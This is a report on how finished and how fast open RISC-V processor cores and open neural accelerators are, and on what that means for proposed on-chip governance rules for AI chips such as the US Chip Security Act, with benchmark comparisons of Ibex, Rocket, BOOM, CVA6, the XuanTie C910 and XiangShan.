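# Open RISC-V cores and open neural accelerators as blueprints for computing without built-in governance

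## What a published chip design contains, and what a governance rule would ask of a chip

An open chip design is a circuit description that its makers publish under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and manufacture it. Open designs exist for general-purpose processors (the best known include Rocket, BOOM, CVA6, Ibex and XiangShan), for a security chip called OpenTitan, and for neural accelerators (NVDLA, VTA and Gemmini), which do the arithmetic for AI models. Universities use these designs for teaching and research, and some companies build products on them.

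Open processor and accelerator designs bear on AI policy because governments have begun to consider requiring advanced chips to carry governance features, which are functions inside a chip that let an outside party verify, meter or limit its use. Open designs generally don't include these features, so a chip built from one has them only if the builder adds them. How much this matters depends on how far a published design is from a working chip, and on what the rules would require.

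### From an instruction set to a working chip

An instruction set architecture (ISA) is the list of instructions a processor executes, with a binary code for each. RISC-V is an open ISA, so anyone can read its specification and build a processor that follows it. For example, the instruction `add x5, x6, x7` adds the values in registers x6 and x7 (registers are small storage slots inside the processor) and puts the sum in x5. The specification encodes this instruction as 32 bits, and changing one particular bit turns the addition into a subtraction. The specification does not fix how many adders the processor has, how many instructions it completes at once or how fast its clock runs.

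The next stage is register-transfer-level code (RTL), text in a hardware language that software tools turn into a chip's circuits. For the add instruction, the RTL describes the logic that recognises the bit pattern, the wires that fetch the two numbers, the adder and the path back to the register. A core is one processor design, and a system on chip (SoC) joins it with memory controllers, input/output and the other blocks of a full chip. A simple core needs little code to handle an add instruction, but a core that works on many instructions at once needs far more, mostly to track which results are ready. Some projects instead publish a generator, a program that writes RTL for many variants of a design from a set of parameters.

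Open projects publish RTL more completely than any other part of a design, and people usually mean the RTL when they say "an open core". Projects publish the rest of the SoC less completely. Its digital blocks are often available, but the circuits that drive external memory and fast links to other chips are partly analogue, and chip companies commonly license them from specialist firms.

In chip engineering, verification means testing or proving before manufacture that a design does what its specification says. A 64-bit adder has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, too many to test, and it is one of the easier parts to verify. Bugs that are harder to find come from combinations of events, such as an interrupt arriving while an addition is still waiting for a value from memory. Engineers run long streams of random programs on a simulated core and compare the results with those of a reference model.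 They also load the design onto an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can run it without a factory, and prove some properties mathematically. Open projects often publish test programs, but fewer publish a full record of what the tests did and did not cover.

That gap has affected what companies buy. According to RISC-V International's *Annual Report 2025*, functional verification remained a significant barrier between 2015 and 2019, and companies began to license proven cores from commercial vendors even though the ISA was free. The admission is more credible because the association exists to promote RISC-V.

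Physical design turns the RTL into a layout that meets speed, power and area limits in a given manufacturing process. Software translates the adder into small ready-made logic cells, places and wires them, and checks that the sum reaches its register before the next clock tick. The foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, usually supplies the cells and layout rules under a confidentiality agreement, so an open project ordinarily cannot publish a layout for an advanced process. A few foundries have opened their rules for old processes, such as SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, which belongs to a generation that leading firms introduced around 2001.

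Sending the finished layout to the foundry is called tape-out. Publication helps very little after that, because the process recipes are trade secrets and few plants can run the advanced ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen facilities making chips below 14 nanometres as of 2023, and names only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as makers of logic chips below 7 nanometres.

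The next stage is packaging, in which the foundry or a contractor cuts the wafer into dies, tests them, and mounts each one so that power and signals can get in and out. This is routine for a small controller. A data-centre AI accelerator, however, normally sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a base with thousands of fine connections, and few companies can supply either the memory or the assembly. Open projects usually publish nothing for this stage.

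An open processor core benefits most from existing software. Because the instructions are standard, a compiler or a copy of Linux written for RISC-V can run on any core that conforms. At the end of 2024, RISC-V International ratified the RVA23 profile, a common baseline for such processors, and Linux vendors such as Canonical now target only processors that meet it. A neural accelerator benefits much less from existing software because it has its own commands, so somebody has to write and maintain a compiler that maps neural networks onto that particular machine.

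### The open standard and the closed cores

RISC-V International publishes specifications for the RISC-V instruction set, not processor designs. The instruction set began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, and the association moved to Switzerland in 2020. Anyone may implement the standard and keep the RTL secret, and many companies do. Three of RISC-V's creators founded SiFive to make custom chips, but the company found this far harder than expected and turned to selling core designs.

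The RISC-V label reveals little about a chip. Nvidia announced in 2016 that it would replace the control processors inside its graphics chips (GPUs) with RISC-V ones, and RISC-V International reports that Nvidia shipped a billion such cores in 2024. Nvidia does not publish the designs of these cores, which are in the chips that governments most want to track.

So figures for the spread of RISC-V are a poor guide to the spread of open designs. The annual report cites a forecast by the analysts SHD Group that RISC-V's market penetration will rise from 2.5% in 2021 to 33.7% by 2031. In the same report, Krste Asanović, one of the ISA's creators, writes that almost every new AI accelerator project he has seen uses RISC-V. Both statements cover any use of the instruction set, whether the chip has a closed SiFive core or one built from published RTL. Conversely, some open designs, such as the NVDLA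 accelerator, are not RISC-V processors.

### Governance features by function

Ansari's April 2026 paper surveys 20 of the hardware mechanisms that policy writers have proposed and sorts them by function. Monitoring detects what computing power is doing. Verification, better called "compliance verification" to distinguish it from the engineering term, proves that a claim about its use is true. Enforcement prevents or punishes a breach. The paper rates each mechanism on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term (needs engineering work but no fundamental research), requires R&D (plausible, but without a working prototype) and speculative. The ratings are based on published literature, not on building or attacking the mechanisms, and follow the more conservative view where sources disagreed.

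The table splits the list by where each mechanism operates, a division that Ansari does not make but that matters for open designs.

| Function | Works from outside the chip | Has a form that needs support in the chip or its firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud billing records (now); workload classification (now, where providers cooperate); customer identity checks (near-term); power monitoring (now, coarsely); chip registry (near-term; trade-data analysis now) | Location tracking (near-term in software, R&D in hardware); on-chip metering (R&D) |
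| Compliance verification | Physical inspection (now) | Attested workloads (R&D); proof of training (R&D); a separate "guarantee processor" (R&D); attestation with licences (near-term on existing commercial features, R&D against strong adversaries); approval of training runs by several parties (speculative) |
| Enforcement | Cloud access control (now); export controls (now); controls on chipmaking equipment (now; fuller production controls near-term) | Limits on links between chips (speculative on the chip, near-term outside it); off-switches (R&D); remote disablement (R&D, politically speculative); compute licensing (now as paperwork, R&D in hardware) |

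Eleven of the 20 mechanisms have a form that relies on the chip, and Ansari rates none of those forms deployable now. The mechanisms that already work act on cloud companies, buildings, shipments and factories. An open design does not by itself weaken those mechanisms. For example, a data centre full of home-made accelerators still draws power, and inspectors can still enter it.

Most on-chip proposals start from two parts. A root of trust is a small protected block that holds keys, checks start-up software and proves the chip's identity. Attestation is a signed statement by the chip about its identity or state, which another party can check. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, already has both, with keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. Some governance features would therefore not need new silicon. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara,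 Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that changes to firmware or drivers may be enough where a chip can already check its own start-up code. An accelerator made from bare open RTL would lack that check unless its builder added one.

Location tracking is the closest to practical use. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be. Ansari reports an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

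Metering is harder. A design by Petrie scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each holding an allowance that falls as the chip computes and that only a new signed licence can refill. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use the equivalent of half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari doubts that a block that small has room for defences against physical attack. Petrie and colleagues have also proposed an auxiliary guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which would monitor all traffic to and from the AI chip. The cheapest option is to reuse the performance counters that chips already have. Ansari judges it the weakest because firmware can access those counters and they were built for debugging.

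A chip could also enforce a rule by cutting its own performance. Under the "offline licensing" scheme that Ansari takes from a RAND report, a GPU would drop to 1% of its performance once its licence expired.

These mechanisms do not have to be perfect to be useful. Ansari argues that tamper resistance should make evasion cost more than compliance for companies and well-funded non-state groups, and should ensure that a state attacking its own chips leaves detectable traces. By the same standard, building a chip from published RTL undercuts a mandate only for those who find it cheaper or safer than complying, smuggling chips or renting computing power.

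### What the law requires in December 2026

No US law in force requires a chip to carry a governance feature. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it relies on figures the developers themselves report. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical way to check such figures.

The closest bill is the US Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Congressional leaders intend to attach it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval needed, Faisal reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell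 Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not released the final text by then. It has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so enactment looks likely, but the wording could change.

The committee's version is looser than an "on-chip mandate". Rehman (2026) disclaims any legal experience but quotes the main clauses in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. A "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical security measure, and periodic on-site audits at the buyer's premises count as one. The Commerce Department would choose among these options and could require just one. If it chose only audits, exporters could comply without changing the chip.

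The duty would apply to a "covered integrated circuit product" that somebody exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The clauses that Rehman quotes cover the movement of physical products. They do not cover RTL files or chips that are made and used inside the United States.

Press reports describe the products the bill covers as advanced AI chips. Existing US export controls identify such chips by performance thresholds, under the classification numbers 3A090 and 4A090. If the final definition is similar, a small controller with an open core will be far out of scope, as will nearly all other chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips made as of 2023. The open designs that matter for this bill are the ones somebody could use to build a chip of that kind.

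The timetable is also slow. Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a basic mechanism, and two years to assess "enhanced" ones. It could then take up to two more years to require those, if it chose to. For a bill enacted this month, the process could run to the end of 2030. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, expect full on-chip mechanisms to need 18 months to four years of development, and then four more years to spread widely. An open design that looks inadequate today might therefore have several years to improve before any hardware mandate took effect.

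People disagree about whether the industry could meet such a mandate. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it, according to MIT Technology Review reporting relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

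Nvidia has since taken a partial step in this direction on its own. On 30 November it said that cloud firms outside the US that rent out its GPUs must use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes this as a step against smuggling and diversion. As a supplier's condition, it does not bind anyone who does not buy from Nvidia. The company gave no start date, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that chip location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026).

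The other recent measures do not require changes to the chip itself. A Commerce Department rule in effect since 19 November requires a licence for overseas data centres that supply more than a set amount of computing to firms headquartered in China (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Of the two bills accompanying the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines.

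### Three claims to test

One claim is that open designs would let people evade on-chip mandates, because anyone able to get a chip made from public files could avoid a rule that binds the companies selling AI chips. It is hard to find a named advocate for this claim. Ansari discusses threats to hardware governance at length, including more efficient algorithms, training spread over many sites, physical tampering and the rise of Chinese manufacturing, but does not list published chip designs. The closest argument in that discussion is Mueller's, that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would take total control of computing infrastructure. That argument concerns machines people already own and does not depend on open designs.

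The opposing claim is that open designs change little because design is not the scarce input. Ansari supports the premise by arguing that hardware governance depends on the concentration of advanced manufacturing in a few firms, but does not draw the conclusion about open designs. O'Gara and colleagues complicate the premise by listing Nvidia for chip design among the concentrated points in the supply chain, alongside TSMC for fabrication and ASML for equipment. If Nvidia's position rests partly on design work that few others can do, open designs might reduce that concentration. How much depends on which part of the design work is scarce, and the RTL may well be the least scarce part.

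The remaining claim is that open designs help governance because outsiders can inspect them. Petrie and colleagues defend a narrow version of this claim. They recommend building the guarantee processor from an open root of trust, either OpenTitan or a similar project called Caliptra, so that the public can audit the logic that does the checking. Their recommendation applies to the security block and does not require an open accelerator. Inspection also covers only the published files. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted at the design, packaging or foundry stage the most serious threat from states, and reading the published RTL would not expose one inserted at the foundry.

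The inspection claim is compatible with either of the others. The first two conflict only if one answer has to hold for everybody, and it may not: a state with its own foundries and a start-up with a few million dollars lack different things. For any particular design, an assessor would need to ask:

- Is it finished? RTL for a core is a long way from a packaged chip with memory and working software.
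- Is it fast, on measurements from silicon and not only from simulation?
- Is it correct, and who has checked?
- Is it enough? A rule aimed at frontier AI is concerned with very large amounts of computing, so the number of chips matters along with the speed of each.
- Whom does it enable that could not have built or bought something comparable anyway?
- Can a rule reach it, whether at the file, the foundry or the data centre?

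## Sorting open processor cores by how finished and how fast they are

People use "open core" for anything from a student exercise that runs in a simulator to a design inside chips on sale. *A Comparative Survey of Open-Source Application-Class RISC-V Processor Implementations* (Dörflinger, Albers and colleagues, 2021) covers four open 64-bit cores that could boot Linux, selected when the RISC-V community's list had 89 cores of all kinds. Two others met the survey's definition but had only a few contributors, no RISC-V chip and no active maintainer. An analyst should therefore find out how finished a core is, and which version reached that stage, before asking how fast it is.

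### A ladder of maturity

Each rung of this ladder adds a kind of evidence that the one below it lacks.

1. Simulation: software works through the RTL one clock tick at a time. Programs run, but very slowly and often against a simplified model of memory.
2. FPGA: the core runs in real hardware, usually at 200 MHz or less. That is fast enough to boot Linux and run whole benchmarks.
3. Test chip: somebody has taped the core out and the chip works, so the physical design is possible in at least one manufacturing process.
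4. Commercial product: a company sells a chip with the core in it and bears the cost if the core fails.
5. Maintained with support: an organisation fixes faults, keeps the design working with current tools and helps the people who use it.

Cores don't always move up the rungs in this order, and they can move back down. Each rung applies to a specific version of a core, not to every version with the same name. This matters most for the fast cores because their developers keep changing them.

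The cores differ in pipeline depth and width. A pipeline splits the handling of each instruction into stages such as fetching, decoding and executing, so that one instruction can execute while the core decodes the next. A deeper pipeline does less work in each stage, which allows a faster clock, but it wastes more work when the core wrongly guesses which way a program will branch. A core's width is the number of instructions it can start in one cycle.

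An in-order core starts instructions in the order the program lists them, so an addition waiting for a value from memory can delay every instruction after it. An out-of-order core can run later instructions first if they don't depend on that value, then puts the results back in order. The circuitry that keeps track of this takes up much of a large core.

### Where the six best-known cores stand

Ibex is the smallest of the six and probably the most finished. It is a 32-bit in-order core with two pipeline stages and an optional third. Its RTL is written in SystemVerilog, a standard chip-design language, and released under the Apache 2.0 licence. lowRISC, a non-profit engineering company in Cambridge, England, maintains it. Ibex is the main processor inside OpenTitan, which the Taiwanese company Nuvoton manufactures commercially, so it has reached the top of the ladder. But it lacks the memory-management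 hardware that ordinary Linux needs. In an AI chip it could check start-up code or manage power, but a larger processor would have to run the operating system.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote Rocket in Chisel, a language for writing hardware generators, and released it under a BSD licence. Its five-stage, in-order pipeline starts one instruction per cycle. Dörflinger and colleagues trace its chips back to 2012, when a dual-core version ran at 1.5 GHz in a 45-nanometre process. They list the U54, a quad-core design that SiFive sells, among its descendants. Microchip's PIC64GX processor uses U54 cores.

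Rocket has reached the market, but customers who want support get it for SiFive's version. CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, now hosts the free generator, which can take some work to use. By 2021, the two frameworks that put Rocket and BOOM onto FPGAs were no longer maintained, so Dörflinger and colleagues had to write their own wrapper to test current versions.

BOOM comes from the same university as Rocket, uses the same language and licence, and can replace Rocket in a chip. It is an out-of-order core with ten stages and adjustable width. As of 2021 it had one documented test chip, BROOM, which contained the second version of BOOM and was made in a 28-nanometre process with a design speed of up to 1 GHz. The third version, SonicBOOM, more than doubled the benchmark scores, but Dörflinger and colleagues list no chip for it, so those scores and BROOM's silicon figures describe different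 versions of the core.

CVA6, formerly Ariane, began in PULP, a research platform run by ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna. This six-stage, in-order core is written in SystemVerilog and starts one instruction per cycle. Its licence is Solderpad, a hardware version of the Apache licence. By 2021 it had been through six tape-outs in two processes, with a top clock speed of 1.3 GHz at 22 nanometres. A consortium at Tampere University in Finland has since put it into a chip called Headsail. These are all research chips, so there is little evidence from products. The evidence of maintenance is stronger, since the OpenHW Group, an industry-backed non-profit, now supports CVA6, and developers have recently added a version that starts two instructions per cycle.

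Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, designed the XuanTie C910 as a commercial core. Dörflinger and colleagues left it out of their survey because it was still closed, but T-Head later released the Verilog RTL under Apache 2.0. The core is out-of-order, with a 12-stage pipeline that can handle up to three instructions per cycle. People can buy it on hobbyist boards, and Chips and Cheese's *A RISC-V Progress Check* benchmarks it against a SiFive core.

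Despite years of commercial use, the published C910 still needed expert work before it could fit into anyone else's chip. Fu, Tedeschi and colleagues (2025), in *Ramping Up Open-Source RISC-V Cores*, found that its interrupt and debug systems did not follow the RISC-V standards, that its memory interface used a private variant of a common protocol, and that many signals were fixed to suit T-Head's SoC. They replaced or adapted each of these parts and then booted Linux with the core on an FPGA.

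Alibaba has moved on to newer commercial cores, most recently the C950 in March 2026. It also says that shipments of XuanTie chips have passed 6 billion, according to a report from a RISC-V summit in Shenzhen (冀, 2026, *聚力开源“芯”生态 国产算力谋破局*). That total covers the whole XuanTie family, so it doesn't help to place the C910.

XiangShan is the most ambitious of the six and the hardest to classify. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology started it in 2019 and now develops it with the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip. The RTL is written in Chisel and licensed under Mulan PSL v2, a permissive Chinese licence. ServeTheHome's *XiangShan High Performance RISC-V Processors at Hot Chips 2024* describes the third generation, Kunminghu, as a 13-stage core that decodes six instructions per cycle.

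According to XiangShan's own documentation, its first-generation chip came back from the foundry in January 2022, a second-generation chip followed in October 2023, and both booted Linux.

The commercial evidence is only weeks old. In October 2026 the Chinese company SpacemiT announced the V100, a server processor with 46 cores. Six are Kunminghu cores and the other 40 are SpacemiT's own X100, according to ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* (2026). *看懂「香山」* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), reports that the Kunminghu cores do ordinary server work alongside the rest. If the six open cores disappointed, SpacemiT would still have the other 40 to sell. Its chief executive told reporters in Shenzhen that the chip's key blocks were the company's own work.

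网易's *包云岗：AI 时代，RISC-V 真正走到了天时地利人和的节点* (2026) reports a broader count that Bao Yungang, the Beijing institute's chief scientist, gave in a talk on 19 November. He counted two chips with Kunminghu cores in 2025 and five in 2026, and said a large company plans to make 50,000 units of its own chip. Bao leads the project and has reason to present it well, but several companies have evidently paid to manufacture the core.

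Support for XiangShan is less conventional. McLeod (2026), in *Two Open RISC-V Projects Chart Divergent Paths to High Performance*, notes that no company sells the core under paid licence terms and compares it to Linux, which others build into their own products. The licence lets third parties sell design services around the core. In May 2026, ZTE's chip arm and Alibaba's research academy joined the Beijing institute in a working group to let each core run several threads at once. XiangShan's repository was active in mid-2026, when the developers removed the version built on TileLink, the on-chip interconnect that Rocket and BOOM use.

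| Core | Pipeline | Language and licence | Who looks after it | Best evidence of maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibex | In-order, 1 wide, 2–3 stages | SystemVerilog, Apache 2.0 | lowRISC | On sale inside OpenTitan chips, with support |
| Rocket | In-order, 1 wide, 5 stages | Chisel, BSD | CHIPS Alliance; SiFive for its own version | On sale through SiFive's U54 |
| BOOM | Out-of-order, adjustable width, 10 stages | Chisel, BSD | Berkeley researchers | Test chip of the second version; third version on FPGAs |
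| CVA6 | In-order, 1 or 2 wide, 6 stages | SystemVerilog, Solderpad | OpenHW Group | Several research chips |
| XuanTie C910 | Out-of-order, 3 wide, 12 stages | Verilog, Apache 2.0 | Alibaba | On sale, but the published RTL needed rework |
| XiangShan (Kunminghu) | Out-of-order, 6 wide, 13 stages | Chisel, Mulan PSL v2 | Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip | Six cores in a server chip announced in October 2026 |

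All of these licences are permissive, so a company may keep its changes to itself, and none obliges it to add a governance feature.

BOOM and XiangShan are written in the hardware language Chisel, which Fu and colleagues count as an obstacle because the commercial software that chip companies use supports it poorly.

A working chip also needs much more work before it becomes a supported product. A co-founder of the chip company RiVAI told the Shenzhen reporters that adapting software and tuning the system can take more than a year for a high-end processor.

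### Work per cycle and clock frequency

A core's speed is the work it does in each clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. For any one program:

running time = instructions executed ÷ (instructions per cycle × clock frequency)

A program that executes a billion instructions takes two seconds on a core that averages 0.5 instructions per cycle at 1 GHz. Doubling either the instructions per cycle or the clock speed cuts that to one second.

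Instructions per cycle (IPC) is the number of instructions a core completes divided by the number of clock cycles it takes. It varies widely between programs. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the C910 reached 2.26 on an encryption program and 0.71 on a simulation of orbiting bodies, so an IPC figure means little unless the program is named. Comparing two cores by IPC also requires running the same compiled program on both, because a different compiler may produce more or fewer instructions for the same job.

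CoreMark avoids part of this problem by counting finished work. The benchmark sorts lists, multiplies matrices and steps through a simple state machine, and its score is the number of rounds per second. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) tests a small core that AI agents designed. The core ran 8,000 rounds on an FPGA board in 10.95 seconds, just over the benchmark's ten-second minimum, for a score of about 731. Dividing the score by the clock speed in megahertz gives CoreMark per MHz. The benchmark fits in a few tens of kilobytes, so it hardly tests how well a core performs with slow memory.

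SPECint is a better guide to a core meant for servers. It is the integer half of SPEC CPU, a suite of real programs such as a compiler and a chess engine. It measures a machine's speed relative to a fixed reference machine, and dividing the score by the clock speed in gigahertz gives SPECint per GHz. The 2006, 2017 and 2026 editions use different programs and reference machines, so scores can't be converted from one edition to another. RISC-V projects still mostly quote scores from the 2006 edition, which SPEC retired in 2018.

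Per-GHz scores have another weakness, because memory does not speed up with the core. A 100-nanosecond wait for memory lasts 100 cycles at 1 GHz and 300 cycles at 3 GHz. A core that scores seven points per GHz at 1 GHz will therefore usually score fewer per GHz at 3 GHz, unless its designers also improve the caches and memory.

### A core that wins per megahertz and loses overall

Dörflinger and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of Linux-capable open cores on identical hardware. They tested Rocket, BOOM, CVA6 and the SHAKTI C-Class, a five-stage in-order core from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. They gave every core the same cache and branch-predictor sizes, put each on the same model of Xilinx FPGA, and raised the clock speed until signals no longer arrived in time. They also synthesised each core for GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometre process, the first step of physical design,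 to estimate its clock speed there.

In the table, the totals are CoreMark per MHz multiplied by frequency.

| Core | CoreMark per MHz | Clock on FPGA | Total on FPGA | Estimated clock at 22 nm | Estimated total at 22 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 2.94 | 198 MHz | 582 | 813 MHz | 2,390 |
| BOOM | 6.25 | 88 MHz | 550 | 943 MHz | 5,894 |
| SHAKTI | 2.84 | 136 MHz | 386 | 685 MHz | 1,945 |
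| CVA6 | 2.08 | 112 MHz | 233 | 738 MHz | 1,535 |

BOOM does more than twice as much per cycle as Rocket, at 6.25 rounds per second per MHz against 2.94. But on the FPGA, BOOM reached only 88 MHz while Rocket reached 198 MHz, so Rocket, the simpler core, was about 6% faster, at 582 rounds per second against 550. On the SPEC CPU2017 programs, Rocket completed only 0.33 instructions per cycle against BOOM's 0.50, but its higher clock speed made it almost 50% faster.

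BOOM was slow mostly because of the FPGA. It was too big for one region of the device, and signals crossing between regions slowed the whole core down. In the 22-nanometre estimate, BOOM has the fastest clock of the four cores and is about two and a half times as fast as Rocket. So an FPGA result may badly understate how fast a large core would be as a chip.

BOOM's speed requires more area and energy. It occupies 0.92 square millimetres at 22 nanometres, compared with 0.22 for Rocket, and when both run at peak efficiency, Rocket does more than three times as much work per joule.

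The study's SPEC figures for CVA6 and SHAKTI deserve less weight than its CoreMark figures. Linux would not boot on CVA6 in the framework that suited it, so the researchers ran SPEC in another, which they knew had cut CVA6's scores on other benchmarks by 68 to 83%. SHAKTI finished only five of the ten SPEC programs without faults. The comparison is also five years old, and every project has changed its code since.

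### In-order and out-of-order cores in one process

To isolate the benefits and drawbacks of out-of-order execution, Fu and colleagues put three cores into the same SoC: the ordinary CVA6, their improved two-wide version called CVA6S+, and the repaired C910. All three had 64-kilobyte first-level caches, ran the same compiled programs, and went through the same layout tools for a 22-nanometre process. The programs were CoreMark, Embench-IoT, which is a set of small embedded tasks, and RaiderSTREAM, which stresses memory.

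| Core | Average IPC | CoreMark per MHz | Highest clock, best case | CoreMark total at that clock | Area at 900 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVA6 | 0.70 | 2.19 | 1,340 MHz | 2,935 | 1 |
| CVA6S+ | 0.94 | 2.84 | 1,227 MHz | 3,485 | 1.06 |
| C910 | 1.61 | 4.86 | 1,718 MHz | 8,349 | 1.75 |

CVA6S+ has the same problem as BOOM, to a lesser degree. Its average IPC is 34% higher than CVA6's, but the extra logic lowers its maximum clock speed by 8%, so the net gain is about 23%. On the orbiting-bodies program, its IPC is lower than CVA6's (0.35 against 0.47) because the added arithmetic unit and the floating-point unit share one path for returning results.

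The C910 splits its work into 12 stages, which allows a faster clock, and executes instructions out of order, which keeps those stages busy. It scores nearly three times as high as CVA6 on CoreMark and takes up 1.75 times the area. Once the target clock passes 500 MHz, it also does more work per joule than either in-order core. This advantage depends on the clock because the six-stage cores need power-hungry cells as they near their maximum speed. Out-of-order execution therefore need not be inefficient, although BOOM, another out-of-order core, looked wasteful in 2021.

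These clock speeds come from finished layouts, which makes them better evidence than synthesis alone, but nobody manufactured the chips. The 1,718 MHz figure is for fast transistors, a raised voltage and −40 °C. Fu and colleagues used 1,300 MHz for the C910 and 900 MHz for the other two in their area and power breakdowns, and those figures are safer for planning. Main memory also responds instantly in the simulation, which probably understates the C910's advantage in a real machine, since out-of-order cores are better at doing other work while they wait for memory.

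### What happens on real hardware

CVA6 is the only core here with comparable figures from an FPGA, a simulated layout and a manufactured chip. It scored 2.08 CoreMark per MHz on the FPGA in Braunschweig and 2.19 in Fu and colleagues' simulation. *Performance Comparison of Academic and Commercial RISC-V Systems-on-Chip* (Stergiopoulos, 2025) reports that it scored 1.98 on Tampere's Headsail chip, against 2.1 in its design specification. The three measurements are within about 10% of one another, so for a simple core, CoreMark per MHz in simulation is quite close to the score on a manufactured chip.

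In Stergiopoulos's tests, Headsail was 15% behind Microchip's PIC64GX per megahertz on CoreMark (1.98 against 2.34), but at least 55% slower on a program that finds the edges in a picture. The image program handles far more data, so the most likely cause of the larger gap is the memory system around the core, which CoreMark barely uses. A Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap hobbyist computer with Arm cores, beat both machines by at least 50% on both programs.

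In *Reality Check for RISC-V*, Lazzeri and Cassano (2026) tested three commercial products (SiFive's P550, the Orange Pi RV2 board and the PIC64GX) and three open cores on FPGAs (BOOM, CVA6 and NOEL-V, a core for space systems). They ran CoreMark, SPEC CPU2017 and Geekbench 6, a consumer benchmark, and recorded how much trouble they had with the software. The P550 was the fastest, about level with mid-range embedded Arm cores but well behind the best Arm and x86 processors. They judged the open cores, as deployed on FPGAs, not yet ready for complex general-purpose work. They also found security weaknesses in the open cores, including the in-order ones.

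That verdict is fair for someone who plans to use an FPGA. It is weaker evidence about chips made from the same RTL, because BOOM loses most of its clock speed on an FPGA. The software problems, however, would remain on a chip. The sample also leaves out the C910 and XiangShan, the two fast open cores with commercial silicon.

### How published scores mislead

The easiest mistake is to compare results from different compiler settings. jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Rate*, a page of privately run benchmarks, lists one Loongson server chip three times at the same clock speed. It scores 1.61 with ordinary optimisation, 1.66 when the compiler also optimises across files, and 1.74 when a different memory allocator is added, a rise of 8% on identical hardware. In the Braunschweig study, CVA6 scored 1.21 on Dhrystone, a small benchmark, but its designers had reported 1.65. The researchers suspected different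 compiler settings or a different version of the code.

BOOM's figure of 6.25 and the C910's 4.86 don't justify ranking BOOM higher, because they come from studies four years apart that used different caches and different compiled programs.

*SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope* (2026) uses a more careful method, comparing Intel, Arm and RISC-V machines with the same compiler version on all three. The RISC-V results come from SpacemiT's X100 cores. According to the paper, the remaining differences still combine the effects of instruction set and chip design. One of the 26 programs would not compile for RISC-V.

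People also read simulated results as if they had been measured on real chips. A simulation may assume that memory responds instantly, as Fu and colleagues' did, and researchers have rarely checked how much such assumptions affect the results. *Bridging Simulation and Silicon* (2025) notes that earlier comparisons of RISC-V cores looked at area and power but did not test whether simulated performance matched that of real processors.

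Synthesis can overestimate or underestimate a core's clock speed. Dörflinger and colleagues' synthesis put CVA6 at 738 MHz in GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometre process, but a real CVA6 test chip made in that process reached 1.3 GHz. The synthesis assumed a hot chip at low voltage, as engineers do when they want every manufactured chip to work.

Performance targets can end up reported as results. XiangShan's English documentation describes the second generation as "targeting" 2 GHz in a 14-nanometre process. The Chinese version has the design reaching 2 GHz, in the same sentence that reports its tape-out, without mentioning that a chip had come back from fabrication. Hot Chips' *XiangShan* (2024), the team's slides from a chip conference, compares Kunminghu with Arm's Neoverse N2, a server core. The comparison showed what the team was aiming for, but it could easily be repeated as a claim that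 the two are equally fast.

### XiangShan beside a commercial core

XiangShan's headline scores have all of these problems. The latest score that its developers clearly describe as measured on a chip is from 2022. The first generation scored a little over 7 on SPEC CPU2006 at 1 GHz, in what they called a preliminary test. Later accounts give much higher scores but don't explain how the team got them.

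| Core | SPEC CPU2006 points per GHz | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| XiangShan, first generation | just over 7 | Measured on a 28 nm chip at 1 GHz |
| XiangShan, as launched in March 2026 | 16.5 | Unstated |
| Kunminghu V2 | 15.31 | Unstated |
| Kunminghu V3 | 22 | Unstated; the code is public |
| Kunminghu V5 | 26 | Target |
| SiFive P550 (commercial) | 8.65 | SiFive's launch figure |

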